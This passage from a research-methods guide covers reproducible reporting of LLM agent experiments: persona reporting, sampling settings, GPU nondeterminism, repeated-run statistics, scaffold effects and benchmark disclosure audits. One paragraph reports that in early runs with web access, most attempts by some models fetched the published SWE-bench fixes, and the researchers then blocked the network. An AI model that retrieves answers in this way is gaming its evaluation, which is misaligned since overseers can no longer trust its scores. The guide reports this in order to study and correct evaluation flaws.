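| Survey responses | "Age: 61. Sex: female. State: Ohio. Occupation: shop owner. Enjoys bargaining: strongly disagree." |

The first two formats differ by only a few words but can set different tasks. "I am" describes the user, so the agent sets a price for the shop owner. "You are" assigns the role to the agent, which then sets a price as the shop owner. The anchoring index could differ between the two, and a paper that said only "we used a persona of a shop owner" would leave readers unable to tell which one it measured. (Batzner and colleagues note that models' responses to the two formats may overlap.)

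The formats also carry different information. The preferences version leaves out her age and state. The survey version is easy to standardise across hundreds of people but doesn't read like anything a customer would type. Real conversations look the most natural, but Batzner and colleagues found that most studies of this kind used modified versions of one dataset, PersonaChat, so researchers still have to ask whether its speakers resemble the people they want to study.

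### What the review of 63 papers found

Batzner and colleagues searched for the word "persona" in the titles and abstracts of papers at leading conferences on AI, language processing and human–computer interaction. The papers appeared between January 2023 and April 2025. Two authors screened them independently and kept full papers that tested at least one pretrained language model. Two researchers then coded each paper and settled disagreements by discussion. They found that:

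- 27 papers (43%) targeted an undifferentiated general population
- 22 (35%) explicitly discussed whether their personas were representative
- 38 (60%) used constructed settings that were unlike the way people normally interact with a model
- 44 (70%) linked to a code repository

About half of the papers mentioned no demographic attributes in their main text. A third used an existing persona dataset without changing it.

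The 35% may be too low, because the reviewers counted only discussions in the main text and some papers may have covered the subject in an appendix. About one paper in nine simulated fictional or similar characters, and there is no way to judge whether a film character represents a population. The low figure is more worrying for papers that use personas to draw conclusions about people.

The 70%, by contrast, probably makes the field look better than it is, because it counts links, and the reviewers found that some repositories contained only sample personas, incomplete generation scripts or little documentation. They couldn't compare the persona datasets directly, so they had to judge the papers by reading them. The search also missed studies that use another term, such as "simulated respondent", and everything in social science journals, where reporting habits may differ.

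### The six-part checklist

The review led to a six-part checklist. The table applies it to an expanded version of the pricing experiment, in which 200 shop owners from a survey serve as personas.

| Part | What researchers should report | Entry for the pricing experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Task, capability and domain | Setting a resale price; anchoring; second-hand furniture |
| Population | Target group, demographic attributes and persona format | Owners of second-hand shops in the United States; age, sex and state; "You are" |
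| Data source | Whether the dataset is new, reused or modified, and how the researchers constructed the personas | Survey name and year; 200 random respondents; a script that turns each row into sentences |
| Ecological validity | Representativeness, empirical basis and resemblance to real use | Comparison of the 200 with all shop owners; a note that real owners would rarely describe themselves this way |
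| Reproducibility | Code, the complete set of personas and documentation | The script, all 200 texts and instructions for running them |
| Generalizability | Comparisons with baselines and between groups; funding, ethics, limitations and the authors' own perspective | The index without a persona and for each age group; funding and limitations |

The checklist's greatest strength is that it separates a realistic persona from a realistic situation. Even if the 200 shop-owner personas matched the trade perfectly in age and sex, readers might still learn little from the experiment about how an agent would treat a real owner who just uploads a photograph and asks for a price.

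Its parts aren't equally useful for every study. Representativeness is essential if the 200 agents stand in for people, but matters less if the researchers only want to know whether adding any persona changes the index. None of the 63 papers included a statement about how the authors' backgrounds might have influenced their choices. Such a statement may help readers interpret a persona, but it won't help them rerun the experiment.

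The checklist covers the persona's format and the complete dataset, but it has no separate item for the instruction that accompanies the persona or for the message that contains it. A team could plausibly complete every item and still omit these, so the checklist works best alongside a full prompt record.

### Experiments that vary the persona

The wording of a persona can have a very large effect on the free text a model writes. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) identified three common ways of assigning a role in 47 earlier studies: directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), in the third person ("Think of a Hispanic woman") and as an interview in which the persona has already stated her gender and ethnicity. They combined these with three ways of conveying identity: a name such as "Ms. Garcia", a plain description, or a label and value as in a survey. They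 tested all nine combinations on five open-weight models.

When asked in English to describe themselves, Hispanic personas sometimes answered in another language. With OLMo-2-32B, this happened in 98.8% of responses to the plain third-person prompt. It never happened when the third-person prompt used a name, or when the same plain description was given in an interview format. Names and interviews also reduced stereotyped vocabulary across all five models. A study of how OLMo-2-32B portrays Hispanic people could therefore find this problem in almost every response or in none, depending on a prompting choice that many researchers would consider too minor to mention.

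The effect on survey answers was much smaller. Lutz and colleagues measured the distance between the models' answers and those of real Americans from the same groups. OLMo-2-7B, the model that came closest, had an average distance of 0.12 to 0.14 for every combination, compared with 0.25 for random answers. Two other models did worse than random answers on average, and changing the format is unlikely to fix that. The wording of a persona may therefore matter less when the agent chooses from a fixed list than when it writes freely. The pricing experiment falls between these cases because its agents can answer with any number, but only with a number.

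The method used to produce a persona can matter as well. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) began with people sampled from United States census data, described by attributes such as age, sex, race and state. They then had a model add objective details such as income and occupation, then subjective ones such as political views. In the final version, the model wrote a free description of the person. They also had a model answer questions as each persona.

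In a simulation of the 2024 presidential election with Llama 3.1 70B, the plain census personas came closest to the real result. As the share of model-written content in the personas grew, the votes moved left, until every state voted for the Democratic candidate. Simulations of 2016 and 2020 drifted the same way, although the models had probably seen those results in training. More elaborate personas also increasingly preferred environmentally friendly cars, chose humanities degrees, and favored *La La Land* over *Transformers*. Changing the instructions for answering the questions made no substantial difference.

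All of these personas were meant to represent the same population, so a paper that reported only "1,000 personas representative of each state" would omit the choice that decided the simulated election. The experiment doesn't fully isolate the cause, though, because model-written personas are longer than census rows, contain more information, and also come from a different source.

Other designs separate these factors better. *Pay What LLM Wants* (2025) gives models the same 65 survey answers either as questions and answers or as a life story that GPT-4o wrote from them, so the form changes but the facts don't. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) instead varies which attributes go into the persona and keeps the rest of the prompt fixed. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) increases the detail in steps, starting with a generic Lithuanian employee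 and then adding gender and age. The pricing team could borrow the simplest of these checks by running its trials with no persona, with the survey row, and with the same row written as a sentence. If the index stayed near 0.30 in all three, readers would have less reason to worry that the result depends on the exact description of the shop owner.

### Prompts that researchers can't publish

Researchers sometimes have good reasons to withhold a prompt. *GUIDE-LLM* mentions privacy and length, and accepts a redacted or representative example, or a link to the full text. Length shouldn't be an obstacle, since a repository can hold a prompt of any size. When researchers withhold a prompt for other reasons, the best substitute depends on what has to stay secret.

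If a prompt contains private data, the sensitive part is usually the values, so researchers can publish the complete template with invented values of the same kind and length. They should also run the experiment on the invented version and report both results. If the experiment produces an index of 0.30 with real customer records and 0.29 with invented ones, outsiders can reproduce the second result and have some reason to trust the first. Detailed survey personas need the same care, because 65 answers from one person may identify them even without a name.

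Hazardous prompts, such as ones that get a model to help with a weapon, are harder to replace because a harmless stand-in may not provoke the behaviour under study. A second team could run the stand-in successfully and learn very little. The researchers can publish the surrounding instructions, the categories of request and the number of prompts in each, and give the full text to vetted reviewers under an agreement. Readers without access to the full text can then check the design but not the result.

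Published benchmark questions may end up in the training data of future models, which could then score well from memory. Researchers can release a sample of questions retired from the test and publish the rest once the benchmark is no longer in use. But they should keep as little secret as possible. An outsider who couldn't see the examples in the TAU-bench agent's prompt would have had little chance of noticing that some came from the test.

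In all of these cases, researchers can publish a hash of the full prompt file with the paper. Anyone who later sees the file, whether through a public release or an audit, can use the hash to confirm that it hasn't changed. If the secret text is short, an outsider could hash likely guesses until one matched. Researchers can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before hashing it and keeping that string private until they share the file. A matching hash doesn't show that the researchers used that prompt in the experiment, so an auditor would also need to compare the file with the run logs.

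## Sampling settings and repeated runs

Even with a fixed model snapshot and prompt, chance affects which token the software picks, and the sampling settings control how much. The model gives every possible next token a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / sum_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, p_i is its probability, and T is the temperature. The sum covers all tokens, so the probabilities add up to 1. If only three tokens were possible, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the formula would give:

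| Temperature | Token with score 2 | Token with score 1 | Token with score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Halving the temperature makes the most likely token more common and the least likely one much rarer. If these tokens were the first digits of three prices, the third price would come up in about one run in 11 at a temperature of 1, but only one in 63 at 0.5. At a temperature of 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software takes the highest-scoring token every time instead. Researchers call this greedy decoding.

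Five other settings matter for most experiments:

- Top-k restricts the choice to the k most probable tokens.
- Top-p restricts it to the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.
- The seed is the starting number for the program that generates the "random" draws. The same seed produces the same sequence of draws.
- The token limit is the maximum length of an answer.
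- Reasoning effort controls how much the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

These settings interact, and they affect the output even when researchers don't change them. Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, lists 0.95 as the default top-p for Gemini models. In the example above, that value keeps all three tokens at a temperature of 1, because the probabilities of the first two add up to only 0.91. If the software applies the temperature before top-p, a temperature of 0.5 raises that sum to 0.98, so the third token is dropped. A record should therefore include the defaults as well as the values the researchers chose.

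The token limit can bias a result if it cuts off more answers in one condition than in another. If agents in the pricing experiment wrote longer explanations after seeing the high figure, more of their answers would end before stating a price.

### Which settings closed models still accept

Papers often report a temperature of 0 as a safeguard, but several of the newest closed models no longer allow it. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p from their requests unless reasoning effort is "none", and two of the five models it covers don't support "none". AWS's *Claude Fable 5* lists similarly tight limits for Anthropic's model. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* says the successor's API is the same except for changes unrelated to sampling.

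| Model | Temperature | Top-p and top-k | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Not adjustable | Top-p not adjustable | Adjustable, but always on |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Adjustable only with reasoning off | Top-p adjustable only with reasoning off | Adjustable, including off |
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | 1 or unset | Top-p from 0.99 to just under 1, or unset; no top-k | Effort adjustable, but always on |
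| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Ignored | Both ignored | Not affected by this change |

The Gemini entry comes from a blog post by Schmalbach, a software developer, who cites Google's migration guide. A request that sets the temperature to 0 still succeeds, so researchers could unknowingly report a setting that had no effect. The handling of these settings also differs between models with very similar names. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* shows a request to Gemini 3.5 Flash (without "Lite") that sets a temperature, top-p, top-k, a seed and a token limit. Researchers should check the documentation for the exact model and write "not adjustable" or "ignored" where appropriate.

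Most closed models in the table let users choose a reasoning effort, but the chosen level doesn't fix the amount of reasoning. Anthropic's two Fable models adjust when and how much they reason, and in Huang's trials of an earlier Claude model, the same "low" setting had stopped producing any reasoning by August. The number of reasoning tokens in each run, where the provider reports it, is a better record than the setting alone.

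### Why temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical output

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer. In practice it often doesn't, for reasons that lie in the arithmetic:

1. Computers round. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains the problem with numbers that keep only three digits. In such a system, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. The order of addition has changed the total.
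2. A model's scores come from very long sums. The graphics processors (GPUs) that compute them split each sum into pieces, add up the pieces separately and combine the results.
3. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch affects how the software splits the sums, so other people's traffic can slightly change the scores for a given prompt.
4. A different type or number of GPUs can also change the split.
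5. If the two best tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny change can reverse their order. The model then continues from a different token, and the rest of the answer may differ too.

Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, argues that repeated runs on a shared server differ mainly because the rest of the batch changes, which the user can't control. The calculation is repeatable if the whole batch is the same. When the company repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit. It argues that a common explanation, which it quotes from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), misses this cause. In that explanation, the order of addition depends on how the GPU happens to schedule its parallel work.

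In September 2025, the company measured how much this matters by asking a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

That difference is harmless, but other differences change benchmark scores. Yuan and colleagues ran four small open-weight models with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, which combined two GPU types, two GPU counts (two or four) and three batch sizes. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of one reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups. The length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. The accuracy of a model that didn't reason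 before answering varied by only 1.7 points. Yuan and colleagues explain that reasoning models write much longer answers and often choose between two tokens with nearly equal probabilities. In one example, "know" was the more likely token by six percentage points on one set-up, and "have" was more likely by a hundredth of a point on another.

The 9-point figure is partly due to the test's small size, since each AIME problem is worth over three points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points. That is still enough to reverse the ranking of two models that score within a point of each other.

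Raising the temperature doesn't avoid the problem. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that the same rounding differences shift token probabilities, so they may also affect results when the software samples at random. Fixing the seed doesn't remove these differences either. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* that a fixed seed makes a model's output repeatable only if the model, its full input, the decoding procedure and the numerical environment are also the same.

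### Fixes for models that researchers run themselves

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove much of this variation, but the model will run more slowly. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the routines that add up long sums so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with an improved version of the new routines, compared with 26 seconds normally. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) applies the same approach to SGLang, another inference engine, where a cache of earlier calculations also caused variation.

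Gond, Kamath and colleagues object in *LLM-42* that such routines slow down every request, even those that don't need to be repeatable, and that engineers have to write new ones for each kind of calculation. Their system instead generates tokens at normal speed, checks them, and rolls back if the check finds a mismatch. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the overhead is roughly proportional to the share of requests that need identical output.

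A fix for batching may still give different answers on another laboratory's hardware. Yuan and colleagues address this with LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16-bit numbers but calculates in 32-bit ones, so that rounding errors are too small to change most token choices. With full 32-bit precision, the 9.15-point standard deviation on AIME'24 fell to zero, though small differences remained on other tests. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) criticises LayerCast as slow and still only statistically reproducible. It proposes ReproFuse, which keeps the complete order of addition the same across types of GPU and loses much less speed.

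None of these tools helps with a model that a company hosts. For a local model, the record should include the numerical precision, the type and number of GPUs, the batch size and any deterministic mode used.

Identical output makes a study easier to audit but doesn't make its finding more general. If the pricing agents ran 100 times for each figure in a fully deterministic system, they would return the same price every time. The researchers would have only one observation per figure, and a trivial change to the prompt might produce another price. Ordinary greedy decoding has the same problem to a lesser degree, because most runs are near-copies. Yuan and colleagues recommend several runs at a non-zero temperature where feasible, and 32-bit precision if researchers can only do a single greedy run.

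### How small differences grow over a long run

Differences in wording between runs may do no harm when a chatbot answers a question, but an agent acts on what it writes. Hydari and Iqbal describe a customer support agent that receives the same message in several runs. It asks the customer a question in one run, looks up the account first in another, and recommends passing the case to a person in a third. The agent then gets different information back in each run, and that information becomes part of its next prompt.

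Suppose two runs choose the same action at each step with probability 0.99, and the steps are independent. The chance that they match throughout a 50-step run is

0.99^50 ≈ 0.605

so about 40% of such pairs would differ somewhere. At 200 steps, only 13% would match in full.

Steps in a real run aren't independent. Once two runs diverge, their histories differ, so their later actions are more likely to differ too. But agents can reach the same result by different routes, so the 60% estimates how often two logs would be identical, and the results may agree more often than that.

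In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) separately measure how closely repeated runs agree in their results and in the routes they take. Each measure has a maximum of 1.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Average (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed | 5 or 0 successes in 5 runs: 1; 4 in 5: 0.36; 3 in 5: 0.04 |
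| Trajectory consistency, by frequency | 1 minus the average Jensen–Shannon divergence (a distance between two frequency distributions) of the types of action in each pair of runs | Same actions in a different order: 1 |
| Trajectory consistency, by sequence | 1 minus the average number of edits that turn one run's list of actions into another's, divided by the length of the longer list | "Search, read, answer" and "read, search, answer": 0.33 |
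| Resource consistency | exp(−c), where c is the standard deviation divided by the mean, averaged over cost, time and other resources | Cost of $0.40 on average, with a standard deviation of $0.10: 0.78 |

Outcome consistency measures how reliably an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, which a success rate doesn't show. One agent might solve the same six of ten tasks in every run and always fail the other four, while another might succeed in three of five runs on every task. Both succeed 60% of the time, but the first has an outcome consistency of 1 and the second 0.04. A high value isn't necessarily good, since an agent that fails every run also scores 1.

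The team tested 15 models on 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer service tasks from TAU-bench, with five runs per task. Outcome consistency was low for all the models, even though the team set the temperature to 0 where possible. Agents chose similar types of action from run to run, but the order of those actions varied more. Their use of tokens and computing power also varied a lot, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so.

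The reasoning models had no adjustable temperature and ran on their providers' defaults, so comparing them with the other models partly compares settings. Using five runs also makes an erratic agent look more consistent than it is. An agent that succeeds on each task with probability 0.5 should score 0, but its expected score is 0.20 with five runs and 0.10 with ten. Papers that use this measure should therefore state the number of runs, and readers shouldn't compare scores based on different numbers of runs.

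### When repetition matters more than configuration

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) compares the variation between repeated runs with the variation caused by changing the agent. The coding agents had to find a specialised scientific model, work out how to operate it and use it on one of four tasks: estimating galaxies' redshift from images, answering astronomy questions, recognising a type of DNA sequence and predicting how RNA folds.

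The team varied five features of the agent:

- the information it received, from nothing beyond the task to a full recipe (four levels)
- whether it wrote out its reasoning and kept it for later steps (three levels)
- how strongly the prompt asked it to check its work (four levels)
- the time limit, which was 5, 10 or 20 minutes
- the size of the model, with three versions of Qwen3.5

This gave 432 combinations. The researchers ran each one five times on every task, for a total of 8,640 runs in the main experiment. They then pooled the three tasks on which the specialised model beat the agent's own model, and calculated how much of the variance in scores came from differences between configurations and how much from repeated runs of the same configuration. Repeated runs accounted for about 54% of the variance.

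This figure includes only genuine attempts, meaning finished runs that scored clearly above a trivial answer. The share among all finished runs was about 61%. The researchers report both figures because selecting runs by score can bias the estimate.

The percentage also depends on how different the configurations are. These ranged from no help to a full recipe, and the largest model had over ten times as many parameters as the smallest. In a study that compared two similar prompts, the configurations would probably differ less, and repetition could account for an even larger share. A single run of each prompt would then be very weak evidence of which was better.

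The variation between repeated runs differed across tasks and configurations. In the redshift task, all finished runs with the full recipe matched the specialised model's score. Without any extra information, about nine in ten finished runs failed to make a genuine attempt. Across the whole redshift task, the 95% confidence interval for a configuration's average after five runs was about ±0.69, on a scale where the specialised model scored 0.75. For the DNA task, it was only about ±0.10. Five runs may therefore be enough for one task and nearly useless for another, so researchers should use a pilot to estimate the spread before deciding how many runs they need.

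Unfinished runs are another complication. About 19% of runs ran out of time without submitting an answer and received no score. On the RNA task, 72% of configurations finished some of their five runs but not others. With the small and medium models, a longer time limit let more runs finish but lowered the average score of finished runs. Reporting only that average would have made the agents seem to do worse with extra time, even though more runs produced an answer.

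### Reporting the number of runs, the aggregation rule and the spread

A complete record says how many runs the researchers planned, started and finished, and how they divided the runs between tasks and conditions. It also says how they combined the runs into one result. This choice can change a headline figure enormously. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of success in each run, independently and on every task:

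| Aggregation rule | Reported success rate |
|---|---|
| Single run | 30% on average, but with the most uncertainty |
| Mean of five runs | 30% on average |
| Best of five (at least one success) | 1 − 0.7^5 = 83% |
| All five succeed | 0.3^5 = 0.2% |

The best result of five runs is a reasonable measure if someone can recognise and keep the one good answer, as with a program that has to pass a test. It is misleading for an agent that makes a bank transfer, because the customer gets only one run.

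The spread needs as much care as the average. If an agent succeeds in 60 of 100 independent runs, the standard error of its success rate is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.049

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, from roughly 50% to 70%. Four times as many runs would halve its width.

This calculation is wrong if the 100 runs consist of five runs on each of 20 tasks, because runs on the same task tend to have similar outcomes. Suppose the agent's true success rate is 90% on the easy half of the tasks and 30% on the hard half. The average is still 60%. The variance between tasks is 0.09, because every task's success rate is 0.3 away from the average. The variance between runs of the same task is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the easy tasks and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for the hard ones, or 0.15 on average.

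The right standard error depends on the claim. If the claim is only about these 20 tasks, the differences between tasks don't add uncertainty:

√(0.15 / 100) ≈ 0.039

If the 20 tasks are a sample and the claim is about all tasks of that kind, they do:

√(0.09 / 20 + 0.15 / 100) ≈ 0.077

The second interval is twice as wide as the first. Raising the number of runs per task from five to 50 would reduce the first standard error to 0.012 but the second only to 0.068. Using the original 100 runs on 100 different tasks would reduce the second standard error, which applies to the general claim, to 0.049. Researchers would still need to repeat some tasks to measure how much the agent's results vary on the same task. They can estimate the second standard error by averaging the runs for each task and treating each average as one observation.

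In the pricing experiment, each item for sale is a task. Thousands of runs on a single item would only make the estimate of anchoring for that item more precise. A claim about prices in general requires testing many items and reporting the index for each one, along with its spread across items.

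## Tools, environment and the log of each run

If the agents in the pricing experiment had a web search tool, some would probably look up the item's usual price. Their prices might then cluster around the market price whichever figure they had seen, and the anchoring index could fall well below 0.30. The model snapshot, the researchers' prompt and the sampling settings would be the same with or without the tool, so recording those three isn't enough to identify the agent.

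Coding scaffolds can differ greatly even when they run the same model. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three scaffolds: mini-SWE-agent, Claude Code and OpenCode. Mini-SWE-agent gives the model a single tool, a command line, and ends the attempt when the history no longer fits in the model's context window (the most text it can take in at once). Claude Code and OpenCode add separate tools for searching and editing files, put a long system prompt before the task, and automatically shorten the history as it grows.

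### What to record about the scaffold

Baltes and colleagues require researchers to report a tool's full architecture, including its context files, its catalogue of tools and each model's role. The table breaks this down and adds the environment and the grader, the software that reads or scores the answer.

| Part | What to record | How it could affect the pricing experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Repository and commit (the identifier of one saved state of the code) | A later version might introduce the task differently |
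| Tools | Each tool's name, description and parameters, as the model received them | Agents with web search could look up the market price |
| Memory | What the agent keeps between steps and between runs, and how the software shortens a long history | An agent might remember the other suggested figure from an earlier run |
| Stopping rule | Limits on steps, tokens, time and money | Agents that reach a limit never name a price |
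| Retry policy | Which errors trigger another attempt, and how many attempts the software allows | Retrying until a price appears would hide refusals |
| Environment | Image digest, processor and memory limits, network access | A slow computer could make long searches time out |
| Grader | Version of the code | "1,000 to 1,200" might count as 1,000, as 1,100 or as no answer |
| Several agents | Each agent's role, model and prompt, who sees whose messages, and the order in which they act | The first agent's price could become an anchor for the second |

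The code version matters because scaffolds change quickly. Liu and Han cite a count of more than two releases a day for popular coding scaffolds. They pinned their versions but still had to list a range of Claude Code releases, from 2.1.259 to 2.1.280.

Rules for handling errors are easy to leave out of a report, and their effects can look like failings of the model. Kapoor and colleagues warn that when an agent exceeds the provider's rate limit and its scaffold neither retries nor reports the error, the benchmark counts a wrong answer. In Liu and Han's runs with one Qwen model, OpenCode scored eight to nine points below the other two scaffolds. OpenCode doesn't continue answers that the token limit cuts off, and its lower scores were associated with such answers.

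The computer's resources can also change a score. In Anthropic's post *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, differed by six percentage points between the set-ups with the most and least resources. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since used the post's method to recalibrate time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0.

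Network access matters most when the answers are online. SWE-bench asks agents to fix real bugs from public software projects, whose developers have already published the fixes. In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, 71% of attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked the network. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reran a multilingual version of the benchmark after blocking access to the network and the projects' later history. The score changed by less than one point for Claude Opus 4.6 but by 9.1 points for Opus 4.8 Max.

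Graders can contain bugs. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, some in the instructions and some in the checks. Fixing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but hardly changed their ranking. If a paper gives only the benchmark's name, any comparison with its scores could therefore be off by 12 points. The grader can also be incompatible with the scaffold. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that two scaffolds gave agents one copy of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, while the grader used another. In 13 attempts, the agent rebuilt a component with its own copy and the grader then crashed.

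### Tags and digests

Researchers usually keep the environment constant with a container image, a package of an operating system, programs and files that starts the same way on any suitable computer. A paper can refer to an image by a tag or by a digest. A tag, such as `osworld-env:latest`, is a label that the image's maintainer can attach to new contents at any time. A digest, which begins with `sha256:`, is a hash of the contents, so a request for it returns either the original image or nothing.

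The tags and digests of container images resemble the aliases and snapshots of commercial models. However, anyone can recompute an image's digest, whereas outsiders have to take a provider's word for which snapshot was used.

Publishing only the build instructions isn't enough, because a build often downloads the component versions that are current that day. Researchers should also deposit the image itself, since readers can't recover a deleted image from its digest. A digest also covers only the image's contents. If the pricing agents search the live web, the pages they find may have changed by the time a second team runs the same image.

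### An audit of twelve benchmark papers

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) began *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* with two reports that gave the same model scores about ten points apart on SWE-bench Verified. After an afternoon of reading, they still couldn't tell which report to cite. The reports used different scaffolds, and the official scaffold had changed version in the meantime.

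They then drew up five fields that a reader would need, and one auditor looked for them in twelve papers and their code repositories. Eight of the papers introduced agent benchmarks, and four introduced older static benchmarks, which need no tools. Each field scored 0 if the information was absent, 0.5 if it was partial and 1 if it was complete. A paper's overall score is the average of its scores on the fields that apply to it.

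| Field | Needed for full marks | Mean, eight agent benchmarks | Mean, four static benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | Version, subset and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold | Version, system prompt, tools, stopping rule and image digest | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Inference settings | Sampling method and number of attempts per task | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, money or time | 0.00 | 0.50 |
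| Failures | Named categories, with counts, linked to tasks | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Overall | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

The original SWE-bench paper scored only 0.20. It gave the number of problems (2,294) and the rule for passing, but no version of the dataset or grader, so it got 0.5 for identity. It reported greedy decoding and one attempt per problem, but no dates and no inference engine for its open-weight model, so it got another 0.5. It got 0 for cost, and 0 for failures because it discussed examples without counting them. The paper tested models with a plain prompt template, and the auditor gave it 0 for scaffold, although "not applicable" would also have been defensible and would have raised the overall score to 0.25.

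None of the eight agent papers gave an image digest. MLE-bench, a benchmark of machine learning tasks, publishes instructions for building its image, but different builds will have different digests.

The gap between the agent papers' mean score of 0.38 and the static benchmarks' 0.66 comes from the fields for benchmark identity, cost and failures. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi attribute part of it to the scaffold field, which only the agent papers had to fill, but without that field the agent mean would fall slightly, to 0.36. The cost scores also look inconsistent. MBPP, a static benchmark, got full marks for reporting the computing used in training, while SWE-bench got 0 despite reporting the same kind of information for one of its models.

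The scores also depend on one person reading each paper once. According to the audit, a second auditor might change two or three of them. The audit covered the papers that introduced the benchmarks, and later papers that report agents' results on SWE-bench probably describe their scaffolds better. The overall means are therefore a rough guide at best. The finding about missing digests is more reliable, because a paper either prints a digest or doesn't.

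The auditor found omissions but no false statements. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi conclude that software should write the record automatically, and they supply patches of about 30 lines that make two existing scaffolds save a record after each run.

### How far the scaffold alone moves a score

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that on long tasks, the scaffold often matters more than the choice between comparably strong models. On SWE-bench Pro, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in the same scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in that scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of 50 bug-fixing tasks in a scaffold built for such work and 34% in a general-purpose one.

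Most comparisons of this kind run each combination only once, but Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that identical repeats can differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Liu and Han added the missing control by rerunning agents with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning the agent unchanged. On a larger set of up to 445 tasks, they could rule out a difference of more than five points in eight of twelve comparisons between scaffolds.

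The other comparisons show why researchers can't assume that the scaffold makes no difference. OpenCode trailed with the Qwen model, but with a DeepSeek model it beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the scaffold explained only 0.3% of the variance in outcomes, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. Yet one of the three models did 5.8 to 7.5 points worse in one scaffold than in the other two.

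Several things probably explain why some studies find large effects and others almost none:

- **The model.** *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) gives a range of 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet across scaffolds, but only 73.2% to 77.6% for the stronger Claude Opus 4 and 4.5.
- **The connection to the benchmark.** Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one.
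- **The tasks.** *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how well scaffolds agree on the ranking of models. Agreement was 0.852 on a benchmark about reproducing research papers and 0.151 on one about using websites, though the second estimate is very uncertain (0.004 to 0.577). Large effects also appeared in a preregistered comparison on general assistant tasks, where, according to *Mingbird* (2026), the scaffold moved a model's score by up to 28 points.
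- **The division of labour.** *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that models tied when the scaffold carried out every critical step for them. Differences appeared once the models had to do that work themselves.

Two well-maintained coding scaffolds may give a strong model nearly the same score, but a researcher has to test a particular pairing to find out. Token use can differ even when scores are similar. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent as in a scaffold called Pi. Zhang and colleagues accept model comparisons that run every model in the same disclosed scaffold or in every scaffold tested. These studies all measured success at tasks, so their figures don't apply to a behaviour such as anchoring.

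### What a run log has to hold

A description of the scaffold tells readers what could have happened in a run, and the log tells them what did happen. Suppose a pricing agent sees the high figure and answers 1,000. It may have anchored completely, or its search tool may have returned an advertisement for the same item at 1,000. The dataset would contain the same number in both cases, and only the log could distinguish them. To answer questions like this, it needs to hold:

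- an identifier for the run, its condition, and its start and end times
- the exact input of every model call, including the system prompt and the tool descriptions
- the full output, with the model name that the provider returned, the settings and the token counts
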